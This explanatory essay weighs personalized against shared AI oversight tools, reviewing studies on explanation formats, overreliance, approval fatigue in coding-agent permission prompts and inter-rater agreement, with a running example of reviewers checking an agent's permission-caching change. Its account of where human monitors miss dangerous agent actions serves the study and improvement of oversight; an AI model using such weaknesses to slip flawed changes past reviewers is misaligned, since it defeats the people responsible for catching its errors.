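# Should AI oversight tools be personalized to each overseer or the same for all?

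## What is an oversight tool, and which parts of it can differ between overseers?

Organizations that use artificial intelligence for serious work usually have a person check it. A radiologist looks at a head scan on which software has marked a probable bleed. An engineer decides whether to add an AI coding agent's change to the product. An outside auditor reviews a system's records months later and decides whether to approve the system. These people are all *overseers*, meaning their job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions, and they can accept, reject or stop them.

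In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and stepping in when their judgment, fixed criteria or the law, such as the EU's AI Act, calls for it. They consider oversight successful if it makes bad outcomes rarer or milder. Their framework divides this work into several layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a developer checks whether its accuracy is drifting across many patients, and a compliance officer can demand retraining.

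An *oversight tool* is anything that helps overseers judge an AI system. It might be an alert, a scoring rubric, or a log viewer like the one described in GitHub's *Using the Copilot coding agent logs*, which lets a programmer follow how an agent carried out its task. Very often it displays *explanations*, which are accounts of why the system produced an output or took an action, written for someone who must judge it. According to Gaube and colleagues, a monitoring tool can fail in several ways: the sign of a problem may be missing from the screen, the overseer may not notice it, or she may notice it and misread it. Any of these can lead to *overreliance*, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. Designers who fit a tool to its user mostly hope to help her notice and interpret such signs, but they can also accidentally remove them from the screen.

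### Three reviewers

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe, three programmers with the same job and authority, review the changes that an AI coding agent proposes to their company's web service. The agent submits each change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues inspect before it joins the main code. Most changes need one approval, from whichever of the three is free, and risky ones need approval from all three. Real teams work in much this way. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, the person whom the agent asks for a review cannot supply the required approval, so another reviewer has to.

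Ana has looked after the code for years and wants a two-sentence summary. Ben joined last month and wants a diagram and the agent's full log. Chloe has no strong preferences, but her record shows that she tends to miss mistakes about who may see what.

The agent proposes to speed up the service by storing each user's permissions for an hour instead of looking them up on every request. Pages load faster and the tests pass, but an employee whom the company fires can keep reading its files for up to an hour afterward.

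### Five parts that can vary

The *format* of an explanation is the most visible thing that could differ among the three. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 articles by Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), reports that explanations are commonly divided into visual, verbal and analytic (numbers and charts). Ana could get a prose explanation and Ben a diagram of the same facts.

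Explanations can also differ in *content and level of detail*. An explanation may cover one output or the system's behavior in general, in a line or in ten pages. Ana's two sentences could easily leave out the one-hour delay. How much detail someone wants may depend as much on the time of day as on the person. For *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care, and noted that users wanted only the main point at busy times but put up with more detail on quiet evening shifts.

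The *alert level* is the point at which the tool interrupts. Programmers who use Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, already set it for themselves with allow rules, which let a command run without approval, ask rules, which bring up a prompt every time, and deny rules, which block the command. When users approve each command by hand, the prompts come often enough to cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own allow rules for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but most prompts concern harmless commands, so that figure alone does not show that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans the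 agent proposed, which suggests that they look harder at some kinds of question than at others.

The *acceptance test* is the set of conditions an output or action must meet before it goes ahead. Ana might approve anything that passes its automated tests, while Ben might require a reason for every edited file. GitHub gives administrators control of at least one such setting. They decide whether its AI reviewer can approve changes itself, an ability that is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

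Overseers could also differ in their *choice of tool*. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most began by regrading everything by hand and found it inefficient. Afterwards they proposed different approaches: looking for points the AI had awarded wrongly, looking for students who had failed because of its mistakes, or starting with whatever was easiest. Working in four groups, they then sketched different interfaces, and two groups deliberately left out an accept-or-reject button for each answer. Faas and colleagues did not test whether any of these designs helped people catch more errors, so the workshops are much weaker evidence of what overseers need than of what they want.

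The choice can matter a great deal. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, which replaces the prompts with an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026. The testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them less careful, but that hardly explains such a wide gap.

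A *personalized tool* is one in which any of these parts depends on which individual is using it. Personalizing the format matters least. If Ana reads prose and Ben reads a diagram, both can still see the one-hour delay, and a colleague can check that the two versions agree. But format can still affect judgment. Meske and colleagues cite research in which numerical explanations helped people spot errors while verbal ones made them rely on the AI more. Personalizing the content or alert level matters more, since the first can hide the flaw and the second can keep a reviewer from looking at all. Personalizing the acceptance test is a far bigger step than changing the format, because the same flawed change goes live if Ana reviews it but not if Ben does, so approval no longer means the same thing for every reviewer.

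Claude Code already mixes personal and shared parts. Each programmer can choose a display theme, a team can commit a common settings file, and the organization can impose managed settings that no personal file can override. Alert levels are harder to classify as personal or shared. When Ana clicks "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves her approval as a rule in a personal file kept out of the shared code, so Ben and Chloe do not receive the rule and may never learn that it exists.

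### Understanding an explanation and accepting it

An *understandable explanation* lets the reader correctly predict what the system will do or spot when it is wrong. An *acceptable explanation* meets the test for letting the output or action go ahead. An explanation can easily be one without being the other. Ana may understand from the agent's account exactly what will happen to the fired employee's access, and reject the change because company rules say access ends at once. Chloe may approve a change whose explanation satisfies every item on the checklist without being able to say what the change would do.

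Meske and colleagues similarly separate whether an explanation makes sense to its reader from whether it is faithful to its source, factually true, valid by the standards of the field, and useful for the decision. Making sense is not a substitute for fidelity or truth. They allow an explanation to leave things out if what remains still holds, but not to give a reason that the evidence does not support. Under that rule, Ana's version may be shorter than Ben's but may not give a different reason for the change.

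A reader who calls an explanation clear is also reporting a feeling of understanding, which she may not be able to demonstrate. Some of the evaluation schemes that Zhang and colleagues review measure satisfaction separately from the reader's mental model (her working picture of how the system behaves) and from her performance on a task. A prediction test measures the mental model directly.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking a social media feed. Each participant got one algorithm, with no description of it, and studied a feed of political posts for at least a minute. The feed started with six posts that the algorithm ranked high and six that it ranked low. Participants then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it.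 Each question asked which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would get half of the test questions right.

The researchers expected people to succeed only if the rule behind the ranking was *available* (it comes readily to mind), *compact* (it amounts to a single idea) and *aligned* (the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way). Participants scored 85% on algorithms with all three properties and 54% on the others. No single property or pair of properties made a statistically detectable difference. Technical simplicity also helped little. People could predict a deep-learning model that ranked posts by toxicity, but they did little better than chance on an algorithm that just counted first-person pronouns.

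Participants could score high without understanding the rule. One got 87% by putting shorter posts on top, although the real rule was a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Her theory happened to fit the posts in the study, and about 8% of participants reached 80% or more with theories that had little or nothing to do with the actual rule. The questions also paired posts from opposite ends of the ranking, which made them easier than questions about closely ranked posts would have been. Popowski and colleagues add that catching errors is a different task from predicting ordinary behavior and often requires some knowledge of the system's internals.

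Still, the method applies here. Someone could show Ana the agent's explanation and then ask what the service will do at 9:30 if the company fires a user at 9:00. Her answer would reveal more about her understanding than her rating of the explanation's clarity would.

### Role, preference or record of errors

What counts as one compact idea depends on the reader. A physician may see a single disorder where a layperson sees several separate symptoms. Popowski and colleagues expect such differences to arise mostly between experts and non-experts. If they are right, much of the fitting can be based on a person's role. A *role-based tool* differs between kinds of user, such as operators and auditors, but not between individuals in the same role, so it is not personalized in the sense used here. With such a tool, Ana, Ben and Chloe would share one screen and the auditor would have another.

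A tool can be fitted to an individual overseer by stated preference or by a trait such as native language or years of experience. This is easy, since one can just ask the overseer. GitHub lets each user write instructions for how Copilot responds, and these take priority over the repository's and the organization's instructions. But people may ask for what is comfortable. Some of the graders whom Faas and colleagues studied wanted to begin with the answers that were most fun to check, though how fun an answer is to check is a poor guide to whether it contains errors.

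The remaining basis for personalizing a tool is the person's measured errors. A team plants known mistakes among the agent's changes, records which ones each reviewer misses, and adjusts the tool accordingly. For Chloe, that might mean an extra alert whenever a change touches permissions. This method fits the tool to the mistakes oversight is meant to catch, but it takes a lot of data. In the dangerous-command experiment, each tester saw one planted command, which is enough to estimate a rate for the group but nearly useless for judging any one tester. Even ten items per person would give weak evidence. A reviewer who misses 40% of permission errors in the long run has about a one in six chance of missing two or fewer out of ten, and so looking like a colleague who misses 20%. The rate can also change within a session. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in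 a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### The case for each choice

One argument for personal tools is that an error gets caught only if the person on duty notices it, and reviewers differ in what helps them notice. Ben needs background that would obscure the point for Ana, and Chloe has a weak spot that her colleagues don't share. A uniform screen directs everyone's attention the same way, including to things they would have caught anyway. Fitted alerts could raise each reviewer's catch rate without adding interruptions. Varied tools might also protect the team. If each of the three independently misses a given flaw 30% of the time, all three miss it in fewer than 3% of cases. If a common screen leads them all to overlook the same flaws, that figure could rise to 30%.

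The case for shared tools is that approval should depend on the change, not on who reviews it. A *shared standard*, meaning one set of criteria, evidence and records for every overseer, keeps a flawed change from being approved merely because it went to the more lenient reviewer. It makes a *reproducible audit* easier, meaning one whose findings a different competent auditor would reach from the same system and records. It also lets a team measure *inter-rater reliability*, which is how far several people judging the same items agree, usually after a correction for chance. Three personal tools have to be tested separately, each on a single user, and if Chloe's catch rate drops, it is hard to tell whether she or her tool has changed. If a shared display is found to hide something, one repair fixes it for all three overseers.

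## Do overseers catch more errors when explanations are fitted to them?

The case for personalized tools depends on two assumptions: that a tool can predict what kind of help each overseer needs, and that giving them that help makes them better at catching errors. If overseers differ in ways nobody can predict, the tool can't be fitted to them. If they differ predictably but all do best with the same display, there is no reason to personalize it.

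### Radiologists respond differently to AI help, but experience does not predict how

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed the work of 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Each radiologist reviewed 60 cases and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a rib fracture. The error was the distance between the estimate and the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, so an estimate of 70 was off by 20 points if the reference was 90. The researchers then subtracted each radiologist's average error with AI from their average error without it, so a positive result means the AI helped.

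The results ranged from −1.295 to +1.440 points, a fairly wide spread given that the radiologists' unaided errors averaged only about 6 to 14 points. On whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from about −8.9 to +5.6. Some of the spread is noise, because each radiologist's average covers only a few dozen cases. But after a correction that pulls noisy individual results toward the group average, the half who responded better to the AI still gained 0.47 points, and the other half lost 0.36. A hospital that gave everyone this AI would see almost no average change and could easily overlook that it was helping some doctors and hurting others.

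Yu and colleagues tried to use years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, and familiarity with AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more. None of these factors worked, alone or together. When the three were combined in one model, the radiologists predicted to gain more gained 0.070 points, and those predicted to gain less gained 0.091.

Skill only appeared to be a better guide to who benefits from the AI. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to go with about a third of a point of extra benefit, but this link was an illusion. Suppose a radiologist's true average error is 10 points with or without AI, but she has bad luck on her unaided cases and scores 12. She looks less skilled than she is, and the AI seems to improve her score by 2 points. If a colleague with the same true error gets lucky and scores 8, he looks more skilled, and the AI seems to make him 2 points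 worse. The same luck affects both measures, so they move together even if the AI does nothing. Anyone who wants to fit a tool to people's past mistakes can be misled in the same way.

*Split sampling* removes the problem by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another, so bad luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. When the researchers split the cases this way, they no longer found a statistically significant link between skill and benefit.

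Ana's team could make the same mistake. If it gives an extra alert to whoever missed the most planted errors in March, that reviewer will probably do better in April even if the alert is useless, because the worst score in any month is partly due to bad luck. To tell whether the alert helps, the team would have to compare that reviewer with similar reviewers who did not get it, using new errors.

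The AI's accuracy did matter. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, the AI reduced the radiologists' error by 0.68 points on average. When it was off by more than 80, the AI increased their error by nearly 17 points. The second figure comes from only 371 readings, compared with 176,130 for the first, and Yu and colleagues warn that other things vary along with the AI's error. Still, oversight is meant to catch rare and serious AI mistakes, and the radiologists as a group did badly on those.

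The researchers conclude that hospitals need individual approaches to AI assistance. That seems reasonable, but their results support it only if the hospital tests each radiologist with and without the AI on realistic cases. The AI gave only probabilities, without explanations, so the results concern differences in how people respond to AI advice in general and do not show that different radiologists need different explanations.

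Experience did seem to affect how people treated AI advice in a smaller study of teaching. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students properly, with advice and explanations from an AI. People who had never tutored tended to follow the advice, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. But higher accuracy doesn't show that someone is better at catching the AI's errors, because a person who accepts all the advice of a mostly reliable AI will usually be right and still miss every error it makes.

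### Personality predicts a little

Perhaps personality is a better basis for tailoring explanations than professional background. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI that flagged toxic internet comments. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that mattered most to the AI's verdict and showed their weights in a bar chart. After 20 minutes, participants answered 12 questions about how the system worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

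Only age and openness to new ideas were related to actual understanding. Gender, experience with AI and the other four standard personality traits were not. Older participants and more open ones scored somewhat lower, and a 30-year age difference corresponded to about 1.7 points. Age and all five personality traits together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores, so a tool that used them would predict a reviewer's understanding poorly.

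Most of these participants had little experience with AI, so the study is a weak test of whether expertise matters. Everyone also saw the same kind of explanation, so the study didn't test whether the best format differs between people. Designers need evidence of such a difference to fit the format to each person, and a link between a trait and understanding isn't enough. If older reviewers do worse with every format, for example, they may need more help, but the best format could still be the same for everyone.

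In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalyzed data from 242 people who decided on loan or job applications with AI advice. Some saw a *local* explanation, which lists the features of the applicant that drove the AI's decision, and others saw a summary of the model's general rules. The effect of the explanation depended on *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people low in this trait followed its advice roughly 28% of the time with the general summary and 11% with the local explanation. Among people high in the trait, the rate rose from 17% with the summary to about 24% with the local explanation. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking may engage so closely with a detailed explanation that they persuade themselves the AI is right.

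The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only 133 decisions, and the result is barely statistically significant (p = .041). The effect sizes are also doubtful, since the paper's coefficients imply that people low in the trait copied the AI about 80% of the time on the hiring task when they saw only general rules. I find the crossing pattern more believable than the percentages, but I would not build a tool on either without a replication.

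The larger loan experiment that supplied 146 of those 242 people gives less reason to think the trait matters. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each judge eight loan requests with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. People high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or mental effort. Both results could be true if the trait matters only when the AI is wrong and unsure. A tool fitted to the trait would then help in a narrow set of cases, but those cases are important for an overseer.

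### Tutoring software has the best results for fitting by trait

*Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, by Conati, Verbert and colleagues, summarizes an experiment with a program that teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint problems. The program tracks how a student uses it, predicts whether she is learning, and offers hints if she is not. The experiment compared students who could open explanations of why they got each hint with a group who could not.

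Students low in conscientiousness learned more with the explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students learned less. Strong readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, while weak readers found them more confusing, probably because the explanations contained so much text. Opposite effects like these would justify fitting explanations to each person. The original report, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), even suggests that the program might discourage some students from opening the explanations.

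In a follow-up study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) adapted the explanations for students low in need for cognition and conscientiousness, who seldom open explanations although they would benefit from them. The adapted version increased these students' use of the explanations, their understanding of the hints and their learning, which is an objective outcome.

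A program may be able to identify these students without a questionnaire. In preliminary work, Conati and colleagues predicted conscientiousness with 85% accuracy from about two minutes of activity logs. Need for cognition was harder to predict, and in a music recommendation task, a classifier that used eye-tracking reached 67% accuracy only with data from most of the session.

But a tutoring program succeeds when students engage with good hints, while an overseer has to reject bad output, sometimes despite a good explanation. A design that makes Ben pay more attention to the coding agent's explanations could help him notice that permissions now last an hour, or make him more inclined to believe the agent. The tutoring experiments don't show which would happen because they didn't measure whether students caught wrong hints.

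### The driving experiment

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, tested fitted explanations on people who did have to catch wrong advice. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city on a seven-by-seven grid. At each intersection, an assistant suggested a direction and explained why, and the participant chose which way to go. Because of roadblocks, wrong turns set participants back.

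About 30% of the time, the assistant recommended the opposite of the best direction, and its explanation included an irrelevant feature, such as the weather or rush hour. The researchers taught participants to look for these features, so anyone who read the explanation properly could catch the error. They wrote the explanations by hand in three formats: a sentence, a map that highlighted parts of the scene, and a decision tree.

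In the first study, 30 people used each format for three trips. They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted maps. Decision trees took longest to read, but people were less likely to make several mistakes in a row when using them. The researchers then grouped participants by favorite format and found no sign that people did best with their favorite.

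The second study, with 60 new participants, compared five ways to choose the format at each intersection:

- *Preference* favored formats the participant had said she wanted to see again.
- *Performance* favored formats with which she had made fewer mistakes.
- *Balanced* mixed the two.
- *Random* ignored the participant altogether.
- *Language-only* gave everyone sentences, the best format from the first study.

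The balanced method started from two sets of probabilities for the three formats, one for preference (d_P) and one for performance (d_T). It combined them as

d_B = λ · d_P + (1 − λ) · d_T

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. A neural network set λ by predicting which way this participant would turn. If it was 80% sure that she would turn the right way, λ was 0.8 and her preferences got most of the weight. If it was 80% sure that she would go wrong, λ fell to 0.2 and the method favored whatever format had worked for her before. In short, it gave people what they liked when little was at stake and what helped them when they were about to make a mistake.

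Each participant used the balanced method and one of the other four. People accepted significantly more wrong advice and took more unnecessary steps to reach the goal when the system followed their preferences than when it balanced preference with performance. They also accepted more wrong advice when it chose at random. But the balanced method did not differ significantly from choosing by performance alone or from giving everyone sentences.

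Silva and colleagues infer that balanced fitting will do at least as well as the best single format, so designers would not need a study to find that format. The data are too weak to support this. If the 60 participants were divided evenly, only about 15 people compared the balanced method with sentences for everyone, so the study could have missed a considerable difference in either direction. The method also required the correct turn at every intersection in order to count mistakes and set λ. A tool that could already identify which of a coding agent's changes were wrong could tell Ana directly, without fitting an explanation to her.

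### Why random choice is a weak comparison

The win over random choice does not show that personal tools beat shared ones. A sensible organization would test a few shared displays and adopt the best, rather than pick one at random for each decision.

Suppose everyone misses 10% of errors with sentences, 15% with decision trees and 20% with highlighted maps. Choosing a format at random then gives a 15% miss rate. A "personalized" system that observes each user for a while will learn to show sentences nearly all the time, and its miss rate will fall toward 10%, a third lower than with random choice. But the users are all alike, so one pilot study would have identified the best format for everyone. Random switching may also increase misses because users get less practice with any one format.

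A fairer test would compare the fitted tool with the best single tool for everyone. Researchers should choose that single tool using a different group of people, so that it doesn't look better than it is by chance. The comparison with the language-only condition came close to this test, and balanced fitting showed no detectable advantage over that condition.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt and Chen (2023) present Modiste, a system that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support, such as an expert consensus or a language model's prediction, to offer her for each kind of question. They used simulations to identify the profiles of expertise for which a personal policy would beat the best single policy for the whole population. Personalization helps most when people have different gaps in their knowledge. If Ana is weak on databases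 and Chloe on permissions, a personalized tool can help each of them where she needs it, but if both are weak on permissions, a common tool can do the same job.

### What people like is a poor guide to what helps them

People want different things from an explanation. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) had people rate six styles of explanation for decisions such as loan approvals and medical diagnoses. The ratings depended on the person and the situation. The study measured only ratings, not whether people caught more errors.

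Studies that measured both liking and performance give little reason to think that the two are correlated. In the experiment by Nimmo and colleagues, how well participants thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (0.014) with how well they did understand it. In the loan experiment with 288 people, Cau and Spano found that counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's decision, improved overall accuracy even though participants found them harder to understand.

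In the driving study, even the participants' own preferences were inconsistent. While driving, they gave more positive feedback to the system that followed their preferences, but afterward they seemed to rate it lower than the balanced one. They also rated the system that considered only performance well for accommodating their preferences, though it had ignored them. Silva and colleagues think people cared mainly about getting to the goal. If so, a team should be careful with a "show me more like this" button, because reviewers might later regret what they asked for.

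Fitted content can also change decisions without changing how people rate the tool. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for an assigned ranking, and then ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their demographics and values but kept the recommendation and evidence the same. In this group, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and they moved toward the AI's choice. The two groups' ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and five other qualities did not detectably differ. The personalized group did report feeling more influenced, so a survey that asks directly about influence might detect the effect.

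Several rankings were defensible, so the experiment cannot show whether people got better or worse at catching errors. But it suggests a danger in fitting an explanation's content, rather than its format, to the overseer. An explanation that addresses Ana's concerns may persuade her whether or not the agent's change is sound. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable effect on rankings when the AI matched only its tone to the participant's personality.

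### Fitting help to each person's errors

The remaining option is to fit the tool to each person's behavior. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance stayed stable throughout a session but was only marginally linked to personality. That suggests fitting the tool by observing a few of the person's decisions rather than by giving them a personality questionnaire.

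Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*. Participants played doctors who had 20 minutes to treat as many sick aliens as possible. Each alien was a logic puzzle, and an AI sometimes recommended a medicine. The researchers included probe questions, which were easy puzzles where they made the AI give a wrong recommendation. In the first experiment, two probes were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the half of the group that relied too much on the AI. Personality scores did not improve that prediction, and the traits associated with overreliance differed between the first and second experiments.

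Two items would be far too few to measure how often Chloe misses permission errors. They were enough here because they only had to sort people into two groups, and because people who accept a wrong answer on an easy puzzle are mostly careless. The items seem to have measured willingness to copy more than any specific weakness.

The second experiment, with 526 participants, used the probes to decide what help each person got. Overreliers did not see a recommendation when the AI was uncertain. Careful participants could still see one, since they might check it and save time. For comparison, other participants got the policy meant for the opposite type, advice before every decision, or a random mix of advice before, advice after and no advice. The table shows how far participants' accuracy was above or below the AI's.

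| Help given | Everyone | Overreliers | Careful participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Fitted to the opposite type | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| Advice before every decision | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| Random mix | 0.00 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

Fitting the tool clearly helped overreliers, who did better with it than with any alternative, including a fixed tool, random choice, and the policy designed for the other group. Across all participants, however, the fitted tool had no significant advantage, and its average result matched that of showing everyone the advice first.

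The careful participants appear to have lost some of the gain, although the differences in their accuracy were not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because they accepted wrong advice more often, at a rate of 0.41 under the fitted policy against 0.18 under the random mix. In the first experiment, everyone spent ten minutes with a random mix before the help changed, and careful participants learned to verify the AI's suggestions. In the second, the tool classified them after about six minutes and then changed what they saw, apparently before they had formed the habit. People also relied on the AI more when they got advice before every decision, so a badly chosen shared tool can have the same effect. But a fitted tool has the additional problem of changing the behavior it was fitted to, so a reviewer it labels careful may stop being careful.

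Other trials of adaptive help have been more successful. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) first recorded how 142 people used different kinds of AI help to choose exercises for others. They then trained a system to choose among four kinds of help, such as a full recommendation or an explanation without one. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants did significantly better when the system chose their help to maximize accuracy than when the help was fixed or random.

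This is good evidence that help should vary, but not necessarily from person to person. The system adapted to the AI's uncertainty as well as to the user's need for cognition and knowledge. Some of the same benefit could come from a rule applied to everyone, such as hiding the AI's recommendation whenever its uncertainty is high. The fixed and random baselines don't show how much personalization adds. That would require comparing the full system with a version that adapts to the situation but treats all users alike.

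*Adjust for Trust* (2025) adapted help to each user's current level of trust in the AI. Users worked through 30 problems, and on each one they made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch. The AI was right 71% or 64% of the time. The adaptive help reduced inappropriate reliance (switching to wrong advice or refusing to switch to right advice) and raised accuracy. Trust can rise and fall within an hour, so this kind of fitting tracks a person's current state more than her character, and a label assigned last month would be of little use.

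Some evidence also suggests that designers can improve decisions without modeling individuals. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the designers set target rates for two kinds of AI error: harming a decision the person would have got right, and failing to help her recover an answer she had missed. Tightening these targets predictably improved people's final answers, even though the designers had no information about how much any person trusted the AI.

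A team that fits its tool to its overseers will have to keep refitting it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI assistance for human raters in several waves. Between the first wave and the third, the accuracy of raters without assistance rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the kind of help that had worked best before no longer made a significant difference. Ben's diagram and full log may suit him in his second month on the job but waste his time by his tenth. But a team could update a shared tool too, so this is an argument for updating tools rather than for personalizing them.

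### What students and online workers can show about professionals

Apart from the radiologists and some of the tutors, most of the people in these experiments were students or paid online participants, and many of the tasks were artificial. Such studies can show that an effect is possible, so if people accept more wrong advice when a system gives them the format they like, a company should not assume that its own reviewers are immune. But the studies are much less useful for estimating how large the effect would be at work.

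One reason is that the driving assistant was wrong about 30% of the time, and participants knew what its mistakes looked like. A reviewer who sees one serious flaw in several hundred changes has to stay alert through long stretches without any, and nobody has told her which words signal a flaw. An explanation format that helps people who are looking for errors may not help her much once she stops expecting them.

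Motivation may also affect how much people rely on AI. Swaroop and colleagues found that participants who relied too much on it reported putting in less effort and feeling that they had less choice about doing the task. Their probes may therefore have partly detected a wish to finish a paid online study. A radiologist may rely too much on AI because she has 80 scans to read before lunch, and a lighter workload might help her more than a different display.

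Artificial tasks can also make fitting look less useful than it is. Everyone learned about the aliens from the same instructions, so there were no real differences in expertise for a tool to use. Members of Ana's team do differ in expertise, and a tool that explained the permissions system to Ben but not to Ana might help more than any adjustment for personality. These experiments hardly tested that. Professionals may also need help trusting advice more. The experienced tutors Chen and colleagues studied rejected too much good advice, and a tool designed to make people more skeptical could have made them worse.

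A convincing trial would give working overseers realistic tasks with planted errors and compare a fitted tool with the best common one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in missed errors from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 planted errors under each tool, even if every judgment is independent. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each have to review almost 100 planted errors per tool, so a hospital network or a large software company could run such a trial much more easily than a team of three.

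## How much do overseers disagree, and does a shared rubric help?

When Ana approves a change that Ben would have rejected, their company can write a common rubric and train both to apply it, or it can let each keep a personal acceptance test. The better choice depends on how often overseers disagree and why.

### Measuring agreement

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two people give the same verdict. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 explanations from the coding agent. Both accept the same 60 and reject the same 15. Ana accepts 15 that Ben rejects, and Ben accepts 10 that Ana rejects. They agree on 75 out of 100, so their raw agreement is 0.75.

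They would often agree even if neither of them read anything. Ana accepts 75 explanations in total and Ben accepts 70. If they handed out verdicts at random at those rates, both would accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the explanations and both would reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, so they would agree 60% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement that they actually fill:

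κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high, especially if almost all items fall in one category. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether comments in scientific peer reviews were correct. For comments written by humans, the experts agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for much less chance agreement when one category dominates, was 0.81.

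The choice between these statistics matters for oversight because reviewers usually accept most of what they see. If Ana and Ben each reject five of 100 changes, with no overlap, they agree on 90% of them. AC1 is then about 0.89, while kappa is about −0.05. Kappa describes this team better, since the review is meant to find changes to reject and the two don't agree on any. But with so few rejections, a small difference can change kappa a lot. If they had one rejection in common, it would rise to 0.16.

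*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the disagreement among reviewers with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all their verdicts among the items:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For Ana and Ben's 100 explanations, alpha is 0.376, almost the same as kappa, but alpha is more flexible. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that Cohen's kappa fits only two fixed reviewers who both judge every item. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, even if some ratings are missing, and it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Fleiss' kappa also works for three or more reviewers but treats all disagreements as equally large.

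For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the items rather than from the reviewers. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. The consistency form measures whether reviewers rank the items the same way, and the absolute form measures whether they give the same scores. If Ana scores four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Ben scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the consistency ICC is 1 but the absolute ICC is 0.77. Ben's higher scores don't matter if the company only wants to know which explanation is best. But if it approves every explanation that scores 3 or more, Ben will approve one that Ana would reject.

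### Many studies of AI agents leave these figures out

Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 of them reported no chance-corrected agreement figure. This shows that the omission is common, even among well-known benchmarks. It doesn't show that about half of the field has this problem, because Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate different kinds of failure, and five of the 55 involved no rating.

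Caban also judged that 80% of the papers omitted, misused or incompletely reported these statistics, but this figure is less certain. Caban had three language models code the same papers as a check. Caban and the models agreed well on which statistic a paper used (alpha 0.834) but much less on whether it suited the study (alpha 0.536). Their estimates of the share of papers with problems ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

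Raw agreement can be hard to interpret. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two annotators gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 runs (97%). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, could still be near zero if almost every run belonged in the same category.

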